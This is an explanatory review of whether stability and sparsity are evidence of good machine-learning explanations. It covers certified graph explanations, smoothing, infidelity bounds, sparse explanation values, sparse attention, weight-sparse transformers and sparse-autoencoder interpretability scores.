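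Adding or deleting an edge in the original graph alters only one subgraph, so $M$ such changes can alter at most $M$ votes for any edge. At worst, an important edge loses $M$ votes and another edge gains $M$, so $M$ changes cannot reverse a lead of more than $2M$ votes. For example, if the important edge has 40 votes and the other has 25, no seven changes can reverse their order.

On artificial graphs with house-shaped groups, XGNNCert was guaranteed to keep at least two of the five correct edges under an average of 6.2 arbitrary changes. When an actual attack changed two edges, it did much better than its guarantee. At most 7.4% of its explanation edges changed on any of the five datasets, compared with 48% to 84% for an earlier defence without a certificate.

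XGNNCert's default setting runs the explanation method 70 times per graph, although the runs can be done in parallel. XGNNCert can also reduce accuracy. For PGExplainer, the share of explanation edges that were correct fell only from 0.740 to 0.725 on the house graphs, but from 0.531 to 0.373 on a set of molecules called FC. XGNNCert's proof that most of an explanation will stay the same is less useful when most of the edges are wrong, as they were on FC.

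### Whether steadier explanations are less accurate

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, study this question by optimising accuracy and stability together. For a set of inputs $x_n$, they find the explanations $w_n$ that minimise

$$\lambda_F \sum_n \lVert w_n - \nabla f(x_n) \rVert^2 + \lambda_R \sum_{n, n'} s_{nn'} \lVert w_n - w_{n'} \rVert^2$$

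The first term penalises departures from the gradient, and the second penalises differences between explanations, weighted by the similarity $s_{nn'}$ of the inputs. The user sets $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_R$ according to which term matters more.

If accuracy means matching the gradient, making attributions more stable makes them less accurate, except when the gradient is the same everywhere. For example, suppose two similar inputs to the ripple model have gradients of 0 and 2 for $x_1$, $\lambda_F$ and the similarity are both 1, and the pair is counted once. With $\lambda_R = 0.5$, the best attributions are 0.5 and 1.5. With $\lambda_R = 2$, they are 0.8 and 1.2, and both approach 1 as $\lambda_R$ grows.

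SmoothGrad doesn't reliably trade faithfulness for steadiness. Tadesse and colleagues found that more noise made its explanations less faithful but no steadier for a sum of cubes, and both less faithful and less steady for a sum of exponentials. This is because smoothing changes the gradient of $x^3$ from $3x^2$ to $3x^2 + 3\delta^2$, which adds the same amount to every explanation and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The gradient of $e^x$ becomes $e^{\delta^2/2}e^x$, which enlarges the differences. Smoothing works on the ripple because the gradient there rises and falls within the range of the noise, so the highs and lows cancel out.

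Whether smoothing reduces accuracy also depends on the measure. For the ripple model, the results are:

| Explanation | Average squared error of the slope for $x_1$ | Mean score drop | Standard deviation of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Smoothing makes the explanation worse at predicting the response to a tiny change in $x_1$ but better at identifying the feature whose removal has the largest effect. An engineer checking how the model reacts to small sensor errors should therefore prefer the raw gradient, and an analyst who wants to know what triggered an alarm the smoothed one.

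This helps to explain why the evidence is mixed. Subhash and colleagues cite some work in which smoothing drastically reduced faithfulness and other work in which smoothing was guaranteed to increase it under certain assumptions. Gan and colleagues' smoothing method slightly reduced accuracy for some explanation methods on clean photographs but increased it on noisy ones.

The right amount of smoothing therefore has to be measured for each model. An evaluator can increase the smoothing noise in small steps and plot the mean and standard deviation of the score drop on copies that were not used for smoothing. More smoothing is worthwhile as long as it lowers the standard deviation without lowering the mean. Once the mean starts to fall, further smoothing reduces accuracy in exchange for consistency, and with enough noise the method may give nearly every input the same explanation.

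## Deciding whether stability is evidence of a good explanation

Smoothing and certificates make explanations more stable, but that is an improvement only if stable explanations are more likely to be accurate. Some researchers consider input stability a requirement for any good explanation. Others point out that useless explanations can be perfectly stable and that accurate ones sometimes have to change.

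### Why stability seems desirable

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start from the intuition that similar inputs should have similar explanations. Suppose an analyst explains one malware sample and wants to write a rule that catches the whole family. If a second sample that differs by only a few bytes gets a completely different list of features, neither list is a safe basis for the rule.

The statistician Bin Yu, a co-author of Murdoch and colleagues' paper, applies a similar principle to data science as a whole: a conclusion should hold under reasonable changes to the data and the analysis. For example, a gene's top ranking is a weak finding if removing three patients from the dataset changes it. But the principle fits claims about a population better than claims about a single event. A detector can flag one file because of its permission to send text messages, even if it would have flagged a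 nearly identical file for another reason.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones, because without robustness several incompatible accounts of the same behaviour can all seem to fit. In their example, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article, and one neuron controls the article. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which would not. Only sentences that break this pattern, such as ones about female doctors, can distinguish the two readings.

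The example supports a demanding stability test but not a mild one. Rewording sentences about male doctors would leave both readings possible, so stability under small changes couldn't help choose between them. Lee and colleagues themselves call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient.

A gradient at one point puts almost no limit on what the function does elsewhere. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that the gradient becomes informative if it is guaranteed to stay nearly the same within some radius, even when the model could be any differentiable function with bounded gradients. If the gradient changes by at most $\delta$ within distance $r$, a straight-line prediction of the output is off by at most $\delta r$ anywhere in that range. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$, the error is at most 0.05. Stability thus extends an explanation that is already correct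 at one point to the region around it, but it can't do this for an explanation whose numbers were never the gradient.

### A bound on infidelity

Yeh and colleagues derive a link between stability and accuracy that isn't limited to gradients. They measure accuracy by infidelity, the average squared difference between the score drop that an explanation predicts and the actual drop. Their bound concerns the worst infidelity within distance $r$ of an input:

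$$\max_{\lVert u \rVert \le r} \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x+u) \ge \left(\frac{A(x) - B(x) - B(x-I)}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $A(x)$ is the largest average change in the predicted drop $I^T\Phi$ when the input moves by at most $r$. $B(x)$ is the largest change in the model's output over the same range, and $B(x-I)$ is the same quantity after the evaluator subtracts $I$ from the input.

The proof compares two nearby inputs. Suppose their predicted drops differ by 0.5. The actual drop is the difference between the outputs before and after the subtraction. If neither output changes by more than 0.05 from one input to the other, the actual drop can't change by more than 0.1. The errors at the two inputs must therefore add up to at least 0.4, so at least one is 0.2 or more, and the infidelity there is at least 0.04.

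The bound applies well to the ripple function from the discussion of sharp bends, $f = x_1 + 0.01\sin(100x_1) + 0.8x_2$. Let $I$ lower $x_1$ by 1. Near (1, 1), moving $x_1$ by about 0.031 can change the gradient's predicted drop from 0 to 2, while the output changes by at most 0.07. The worst infidelity nearby must therefore be at least $((2 - 0.14)/2)^2$, or about 0.86. It is actually about 1, because the true drop is close to 1 everywhere and the gradient's predicted drop is 0 in some places and 2 in others.

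But if $I$ lowers $x_1$ by only 0.001, the predicted drop can change by at most 0.002. That is less than the change in the output over the noise range, so the bound no longer rules anything out. This is the right result, because the gradient predicts the effect of such a tiny change almost perfectly.

The inequality also requires $A$ to be larger than the two $B$ terms together, a condition missing from its printed form. Otherwise the bracket is negative, and squaring it produces a false bound. For example, if $f(x) = 3x$ is explained by its weight of 3 and $r = 0.1$, the explanation never changes and is always exactly right, but the right-hand side is $(-0.6/2)^2 = 0.09$.

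With the condition in place, the bound implies that when an explanation changes much more than the model does, this is evidence that the explanation is inaccurate. It doesn't imply that a stable explanation is accurate. Yeh and colleagues' results for ImageNet, averaged over 50 images, show that stability can be a poor guide to accuracy. Sensitivity is the largest change found in the explanation under small changes to the image. Lower values are better in both columns. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

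| Explanation | Sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, smoothed | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Gradient | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Explanation optimised for low infidelity | 1.33 | 0.04 |

The least stable explanation was by far the most accurate. Yeh and colleagues gave it an advantage by constructing it to minimise infidelity, the measure of accuracy used here, but stability and accuracy were not closely related among the other explanations either. Smoothing cut the sensitivity of guided backpropagation by more than half without changing its infidelity. On handwritten digits, however, the optimised explanation was both the most stable and the most accurate.

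### Stable explanations that explain nothing

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) point out in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* that a system that gave every input the same explanation would be perfectly stable, however wrong the explanation was. Stability is therefore not sufficient for a good explanation. Yeh and colleagues likewise note that a constant explanation minimises their sensitivity measure.

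*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* includes a constant explanation in its experiments. The paper introduces the Explanation Reliability Index, which converts the average change in an explanation, $\Delta$, into a score of $1/(1+\Delta)$, so that 1 means no change. On a version that compares explanations at successive moments in a time series, the constant explanation scored 1, but its top features predicted the target with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of zero. The gradient multiplied by the input scored only 0.21, but its top features had an $R^2$ of 0.87.

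The paper concludes that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The experiment supports only the claim that it is not sufficient, because the most useful explanation had the lowest score. That low score doesn't indicate a flaw in the explanation, since the input changes from one moment to the next. Under small random noise, the explanation scored about 0.88. The researchers' own explanation method, MCIR, scores 1 throughout, but they state that its change is zero by construction, so the score isn't evidence in its favour.

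### Accurate explanations of unstable models

Whether a good explanation must be stable depends on the model. Laugel and colleagues illustrate this with three neighbouring inputs and their counterfactual explanations, which are the smallest changes that would alter each prediction. Two of the inputs have different explanations because they lie closest to different parts of the decision boundary. The third input's explanation differs because the classifier behaves erratically nearby. The explanation method is not at fault in either case.

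Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, make the general point that if a model's behaviour changes abruptly, faithful explanations will change too. Instability can therefore be a failure or a desired property, depending on its cause and on what the user needs. Someone who wants an explanation of one exact input should expect less stability than someone who wants a rule for a whole region. For this reason, Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness first. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) argues that we should demand robust attributions only when the model is robust.

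*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proves a theorem along these lines. It calls an explanation method $E$ locally faithful at $x$ if there is a constant $c > 0$ such that, for every nearby input $x'$,

$$d\big(E(x), E(x')\big) \ge c\,\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert$$

This means the explanation must change by at least a fixed fraction $c$ of the change in the output. If the model is discontinuous at $x$, its output jumps by at least some amount $\eta$ for inputs $x'$ arbitrarily close to $x$, so the explanation must jump by at least $c\eta$. Stability requires the change in the explanation to shrink to zero as $x'$ approaches $x$, so no locally faithful method can be stable at $x$.

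The proof is sound, but the result depends heavily on its definition of faithfulness, which rules out some correct explanations. A linear model's weights describe the model exactly, but they fail the condition because they are the same for every input while the output varies. The same paper uses these weights elsewhere as an example of perfect stability. The condition also admits wrong explanations. A method that always credited the first feature with the whole difference between the output and a fixed baseline value would satisfy it with $c = 1$.

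The theorem is still relevant to many common methods. Shapley values are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. If the baseline is fixed and the output jumps by 0.3, the attributions must change by at least 0.3 in total. For example, a decision tree might score traffic as 0.9 likely to be an attack above 500 packets per second and 0.6 below. Two records at 499.9 and 500.1 packets per second are practically identical, but their Shapley values have to differ. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Srinivas and Fleuret proved a related result for piecewise linear models, where a complete method can't give explanations that depend only on the weights of the linear piece containing the input.

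Most neural networks have continuous outputs, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, although an output can change steeply enough to have much the same effect. Filtering out noisy copies whose output changes too much removes many of the problem cases. Tolay's limit of 0.05 on changes in confidence, for example, would exclude the second traffic record. The theorem is a good reason to measure stability only on copies where the output stays about the same, rather than to stop measuring it.

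Even with such a filter, stability can still conflict with usefulness when the output barely changes. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and change continuously with the input. Providing recourse roughly means pointing a person towards a change that would improve the model's decision.

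A model with one feature $x$ and the score $|x|$ shows why. Suppose the model approves applicants with a score of at least 1, and applicants can change $x$ by at most 1. An applicant at 0.1 can reach approval only by increasing $x$, so the attribution should be positive, while at −0.1 it should be negative because only decreasing $x$ leads to approval. A continuous attribution must be zero somewhere in between, and an applicant at that point gets no direction even though approval is within reach. The scores at 0.1 and −0.1 are identical, so no filter on the output would separate these two applicants.

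### Two features with the same information

An explanation can also be unstable when the model is as smooth as possible. Let $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same value, such as two copies of one sensor reading. An explanation method that picks one of them at random as the most important feature selects different features in half of all pairs of runs. But if both features equal 1, setting either to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, so the variance of the score drop is zero.

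The table below adds a third feature, $x_3$, which the model ignores, to allow a comparison with other methods. All three features equal 1. The score drop comes from removing the top feature, and infidelity is the average over removing each feature alone.

| Method | Two runs name the same top feature | Score drop | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All credit to $x_1$ or $x_2$ at random | 50% | 0.5 | 0.17 |
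| All credit to $x_1$ | 100% | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| All credit to $x_3$ | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Half each to $x_1$ and $x_2$, ties go to $x_1$ | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |

Always choosing $x_1$ makes the first method perfectly stable without making it any more accurate. The method that always picks $x_3$ is just as stable, even though it has found nothing. We therefore can't use stability to rank these methods by accuracy, but the score drop at least separates the third from the rest.

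The score drop is the same for the random method and the even split, even though only the even split correctly predicts what happens when someone removes $x_2$. In this case, disagreement between runs is a useful hint that an explanation naming a single feature has left out an equally important one. An analyst who saw $x_1$ in one run and $x_2$ in the next could remove both, which would lower the score to zero.

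If noise alters the two features separately, the drop varies only slightly. At $x_1 = 1.02$ and $x_2 = 0.98$, for example, it is 0.51 or 0.49, depending on which feature is chosen. A method that ranked the features by their contributions would keep changing its top feature under such noise, and each change would be correct.

Researchers disagree about how an explanation should treat duplicates. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* argues that they should count as one feature, so that recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit doesn't change how important temperature seems. In its test with a duplicated motion sensor reading, integrated gradients gave 0.42 to the original and 0.40 to the copy, which the paper regards as a fault. Merging the two makes sense for a reader interested in temperature or motion. But if the network uses both inputs about equally, as $f$ does, the split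 describes the network correctly.

Duplicate features cause a different problem when the model is retrained. Two training runs on the same data can produce equally good models, one relying more on $x_1$ and the other more on $x_2$. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if the two features play symmetric roles in the data, a ranking that stays the same across such models can agree with the individual model at most half the time, which is no better than chance. An accurate ranking therefore has to change with the model, while a stable one describes the data. This result concerns retraining, so it doesn't imply that rankings for one fixed model must change under input noise.

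Input stability measures whether two analysts with slightly different copies of a file would see the same features, while the variance of accuracy measures whether the features each of them saw would matter about equally to the detector. Analysts need input stability if they have to write consistent reports or explain to a customer why two similar applications got different reasons. To know whether they can trust whichever list they happen to receive, they need the average and the variance of the score drop.

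### Criteria that also require explanations to differ

One response to the constant explanation is to require change as well as stability. The philosophers Annika Schuster and Florian Boge do this in *How can we trust opaque systems?*. They start from a problem that makes consistency attractive: no one has the correct explanation of a deep network to compare others with. Their criterion for a single method, explanation method robustness, has two parts:

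$$d'(z_i, z_j) < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_i), X(z_j)\big) < \delta$$

$$d'(z_i, z_j) > \varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_i), X(z_j)\big) > \delta'$$

Each $z$ is an input paired with the model's output, and $X(z)$ is the explanation. Similar cases must have similar explanations, and clearly different cases must have different ones. The Greek letters are tolerances that depend on the context.

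Including the output in $z$ avoids much of the difficulty with unstable models. If a tiny change to an image flips the prediction, the two cases count as different, and their explanations should differ too. Requiring different explanations for different cases also rules out a constant explanation, which is the same for every case. A version of this requirement for whole models reveals a known failure of saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that matter. Many types of saliency map look very similar for a trained network and an untrained one with random weights.

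The criteria still don't test accuracy. Multiplying every input value by the model's score would usually produce similar "explanations" for similar cases and different ones for different cases, but without any information about which features the model used. The weights of a linear model are a correct explanation, yet they again fail the requirement that different cases have different explanations. Schuster and Boge allow some exceptions, requiring only that different cases rarely share an explanation, but with a linear model all cases share one. They describe their criteria as necessary for trust and agree that consistency alone doesn't guarantee correctness.

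Their other criterion, explanatory robustness, requires several methods with the same goal to agree, on the grounds that methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose two methods each find the most important of ten features 60% of the time, and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. If their errors are independent and they name the same feature, that feature is the right one with a probability of about 95%. The probability stays at 60% if they always make the same errors, because then they agree whether they are right or wrong.

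Agreement between LIME and SHAP is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because both rely on altered copies of the input, and a model designed to behave differently on those copies can make both explanations misleading. Disagreement doesn't prove an error either. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the credit between the inputs differently even when both are computed correctly.

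### Features from sparse autoencoders

The same questions arise when researchers label parts of a model as concepts, as they often do with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Lee and colleagues judge four families of interpretability methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. SAEs fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. None of the four families meets all three standards.

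Lee and colleagues present evidence about changes larger than input noise. The concepts that an SAE recovers depend on the data used to train it. In one case they cite, researchers used chat-format conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. Steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature to change the model's behaviour, can also work on some inputs and fail or have side effects on others.

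SAE features can still be useful. Lee and colleagues describe Sieve, a set of SAEs trained on programming data. Strengthening its features for regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, improved the model's performance on tasks that needed them. This is evidence that the features influence the model's behaviour, but not that an SAE trained on other data would find the same features, or that they are the units in which the model represents regular expressions. As with the duplicate sensor readings, several descriptions may work equally well.

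How much stability matters depends on the claim. An engineer who only wants better code needs the intervention to work on the inputs the model will receive, and can test that directly. A researcher who claims to have found the model's concept of refusal needs the feature to keep its meaning in other contexts, because the claim is about the model in general. Yu's principle therefore applies fully to the researcher's claim but only partly to the engineer's.

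### How much weight stability deserves

Stability is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that accurate methods are more likely to be stable than inaccurate ones. Here is an invented example in which half of the candidate explanation methods are accurate:

| | Smooth model | Model with sharp jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate methods that are stable | 95% | 30% |
| Inaccurate methods that are stable | 60% | 60% |
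| Chance that a stable method is accurate | 61% | 33% |
| Chance that an unstable method is accurate | 11% | 64% |

For the smooth model, finding that a method is stable raises the chance that it is accurate only from 50% to 61%, because many inaccurate methods are stable too. Finding that it is unstable is more informative, since that lowers the chance to 11%. For the model with sharp jumps, stability instead lowers the chance that a method is accurate, because an accurate method's explanations have to change where the model jumps.

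To use stability as evidence, an evaluator therefore has to know whether the behaviour that the explanation describes stays steady under noise. A steady output doesn't guarantee this, as the applicants at 0.1 and −0.1 show. For score drops, the evaluator can check by removing the original explanation's top features from every noisy copy. If the drop hardly varies but the explanation keeps changing, the cause is either a tie between equally important features or an error in the method. In a tie, removing each new explanation's top features still produces a large drop, while an error makes the drop smaller on some copies.

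## Deciding whether sparsity is evidence of interpretability

Many researchers expect a good explanation to be sparse as well as stable. A sparse explanation gives all but a few features or parts weights at or near zero. Sparsity could make an explanation easier to read, make it more accurate, or show that it corresponds to real parts of the model. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

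### How to measure sparsity

The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of nonzero entries, or $L_0$ norm. It suits a model's weights or the active features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), where many values can be exactly zero. The measure is less useful for feature attribution, because an explanation that gives 5,000 features tiny but nonzero attributions would count as completely dense.

Warnecke and colleagues instead measure how closely attributions cluster around zero. They scale an explanation's attributions to the range from −1 to 1, make a normalised histogram $h$ of them, and calculate the share within a distance $r$ of zero:

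$$\mathrm{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(x)\,dx$$

In a sparse explanation, this "mass around zero" is close to 1 even when $r$ is small. A larger area under the curve between $r = 0$ and $r = 1$ means a sparser explanation. If scaling means dividing by the largest absolute attribution, the area is 1 minus the average absolute value of the scaled attributions. For example, attributions of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have an average of 0.625, so the area is 0.375.

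These are the areas for the four security systems (higher is sparser):

| System | IG | LRP | Gradient | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.757 | 0.681 | 0.783 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.752 | 0.727 | 0.716 |
| DAMD | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.713 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.839 | 0.827 | 0.816 | 0.745 | 0.416 | 0.813 |

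On DAMD, which reads an app's raw instructions, the average attribution was about a thousandth of the largest for integrated gradients (IG) and more than a third of the largest for LEMNA. For one malicious app, 14 features had a scaled attribution above 0.2 under LRP, compared with 2,048 under LEMNA. An analyst can check 14 instructions by hand but not 2,048. LEMNA scores low on VulDeePecker partly because its design encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar attributions.

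The measure depends heavily on the largest attribution. If one feature has an attribution of 100 and 99 others have 10 each, the area is 0.89, although the top feature accounts for only 9% of the total. An explanation method can also increase the area without finding anything new. For example, cubing the attributions 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 raises the area from 0.375 to 0.589 but doesn't change the order of the features, so the score drop stays the same.

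### Sparse explanations can be inaccurate

Warnecke and colleagues treat accuracy and sparsity as separate requirements. A method is sparse but inaccurate if it assigns high relevance to a few meaningless features, and it can be accurate without being sparse if it marks every feature as relevant but ranks the right ones highest.

In their results, the six methods rank in the same order by sparsity as by accuracy on Mimicus+ and DAMD, but on VulDeePecker the rank correlation is only 0.14. LIME was the most accurate method there and the second least sparse, whereas SHAP was the least accurate but almost as sparse as the plain gradient. On DAMD, the gradient's explanations were very sparse, at 0.949, yet removing their top features barely lowered the detector's score. Choosing the sparsest method would have worked well on some of these systems, but nobody could have known which ones without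 also measuring accuracy.

Whether a short explanation can be accurate depends on the model. Suppose a score of 1 is the sum of contributions of 0.01 from each of 100 features. Removing any ten features lowers the score by 0.1, so all lists of ten features are equally accurate, and each leaves out 90% of what the model relied on.

Murdoch and colleagues recommend sparsity on a similar condition, which is that practitioners believe the outcome depends on only a few signals. If that belief is right, limiting the number of nonzero parameters may make the model both easier to understand and more accurate. Genomics is a typical case, since datasets can contain thousands or millions of features and biologists need a short list of candidates for further experiments. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting the parameters unless the same ones stay nonzero when the data changes slightly.

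Their condition concerns the relationship in the data, but a post-hoc explanation describes a model, which may not have learned a sparse relationship. In Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, for example, only four of 16 features carried information about the label, but a linear model could use the other 12 to subtract noise. An explanation that named only the four informative features would describe the task correctly but omit features that such a model uses.

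### Sparse explanations of single decisions

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues have done the most to develop sparsity as a goal in its own right. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, call it "a central aspect of interpretability", partly because people can keep only about seven items in mind at once. Researchers have traditionally applied this limit to whole models, for instance by restricting the number of terms in a formula. But someone refused a loan needs to know the few factors that decided their application, not every factor the bank's model might use.

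Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, therefore propose the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), which measures the sparsity of a single decision. One version, SEV⁻, is the smallest number of features that one must set to reference values to reverse the prediction:

$$\mathrm{SEV}^-(x) = \min\left\{\, |S| : f(x_{S \to \tilde{x}}) \neq f(x) \right\}$$

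Here $\tilde{x}$ is the reference, such as the average applicant whom the model approves, and $x_{S \to \tilde{x}}$ is the input after the features in $S$ take their reference values. In one example, the model gives a high-risk rating to an applicant who rents a home, wants to borrow more than 10,000 and has a high-school education. No single change reverses the rating, but changing the loan amount together with either the housing status or the education level does. The SEV⁻ is therefore 2, and two analysts could report different, equally short explanations without either being wrong.

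A model doesn't have to be sparse to have sparse explanations. On a German credit dataset, three kinds of complex model that used up to all 20 features had low average SEV⁻ values, between 1.58 and 1.74, without any special training. Sun and colleagues also trained models to lower a related measure, SEV⁺, which starts from the reference and counts the features that must take the applicant's values before the prediction becomes positive. On census data about income, a linear classifier with 88% of its coefficients at zero had an average SEV⁺ of 1.95. After the special training, a linear classifier with no zero coefficients reached 1.00, the lowest possible value.

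Anyone with access to the model can check an SEV explanation by making the changes and running the model again. This is in effect a removal test with the reference as the replacement, so the result depends on which reference is used. In Sun, Wang and Rudin's credit applicant example, allowing the reference to shift reduced the number of changes from three to two. They point out that SEV tends to be lower when the reference is far from the applicant, which can produce absurd advice. A 21-year-old might be told that 15 years of credit history instead of three would have led to approval, which would have required borrowing at the age of six.

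A low SEV⁻ also doesn't mean that the remaining features were unimportant. Suppose six features contribute 0.1 each to a risk score of 0.6, and the bank rejects anyone above 0.55. Changing any one of them reverses the decision, so SEV⁻ is 1. An explanation based on that one feature is correct about how to reverse the decision, but it omits five-sixths of the score.

### What people do with shorter models

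If the argument from human limits is right, people should do better with a model that uses fewer features. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Each participant saw a model with either two or eight features, and its internals were either visible ("clear") or hidden (a black box). All versions predicted the same price for each apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

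In the first experiment, each participant saw twelve apartments. They guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual (one had three bathrooms in 726 square feet), and the model made large errors on them.

People who saw the clear two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow them significantly more closely when doing so would have helped. People who saw a clear model were also worse than people who saw a black box at correcting the model's large errors. The second experiment, which used typical prices for the whole country, gave much the same results.

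The third experiment showed no difference in correcting errors, possibly because participants made their own estimates before seeing the model and so noticed the unusual apartments sooner. The fourth supported this idea, because the disadvantage of a clear model disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the visible details overloaded people. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, participants who saw the clear eight-feature model were the worst at guessing its predictions and also estimated prices less accurately, which fits this explanation.

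When people can see a model's internals, they can predict its output more easily if it uses fewer features. But having fewer features didn't help them decide when to overrule the model, as a malware analyst must when it raises a false alarm. The experiments compared models that use few features with models that use many, rather than short and long explanations of one complex model, and experienced analysts might behave differently.

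### Making the network itself sparse

Some researchers build sparsity into a network, hoping to make its internal workings readable. An early attempt applied sparsity to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights positions in a text when it combines information from them. Ordinary attention gives every position some weight, while sparse attention gives many positions a weight of exactly zero. Several researchers assumed that the positions with nonzero weight would show which words mattered.

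*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested the assumption that sparsity makes attention easier to interpret, using film reviews and news posts. Sparse attention may not show which words matter, because attention usually weights internal representations rather than words. If a model puts all its weight on the first position, but the representation there is an even mixture of every word, every word matters equally.

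To find out how mixed the representations were, Meister and colleagues used gradients to estimate each word's influence on each representation. They summarised the spread as an entropy between 0 (a single word has all the influence) and 1 (all words have the same influence). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparse attention and from 0.48 to 0.93 with ordinary attention. In a 100-word text, an entropy of 0.7 is equivalent to about 25 words sharing the influence equally. Sparse attention also did not limit influence over the final prediction to a few words. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and word importance even fell as attention became sparser.

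Measures of word importance can be wrong, and Meister and colleagues mention a study by Treviso and Martins that found sparse attention helpful under a different measure. Still, their own result has a plausible explanation, since sparse attention limits only one step of the computation and the network can still mix information in the others.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

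They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every other part of the network at its average activation. At any level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only a task's circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

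The circuit that closes strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention component then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

A circuit for closing lists provided a stronger test. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold to determine whether the text is inside a nested list. Gao and colleagues used this mechanism to predict two mistakes. A very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list with too many. The complete model made both mistakes, and dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists.

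These predictions are better evidence than the small size of the circuits. Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size by counting its connections, which are the nonzero weights between its parts. If ten parts feed into ten others, a dense model has up to 100 connections between them, while a sparse one may have only a few. Part of the 16-fold difference in size therefore follows from this way of counting. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that size is only a proxy for being understandable. They picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each one.

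The method also has practical limits. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and circuits for harder tasks still contain parts that serve several purposes. The most important limit is that training a new sparse model doesn't explain a model already in use. As a first step towards explaining existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, together with functions that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to produce a single quotation mark.

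A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in a dense model. It also treats weights of zero as trivially interpretable. These need to be counted separately, because in a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000, 99.9% of the weights would be interpretable even if nobody understood any of the nonzero ones.

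### Sparse features from random networks

SAEs, by contrast, impose sparsity on the activations of a model that is already trained. Researchers commonly judge the resulting features by an interpretability score. A language model describes a feature, and the score measures how well the same model or another one can predict from the description where the feature will be active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested automated interpretability scores on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Such a network has learned nothing, so its SAE features should score badly. In many cases they scored about as well as features from the trained network, particularly in the largest model, though the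 gap was wider in small models. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control test that kept the trained network but gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

Features became more complex in later layers of trained networks but not of random networks, where they tended to respond to only one or a few words. The score did not capture this difference. A feature that responds only to "because" is easy to describe, and the description is correct even in a random network, since the network still passes on some information about which word it received. A high score is therefore evidence that the description fits the feature, but not that the network learned the feature.

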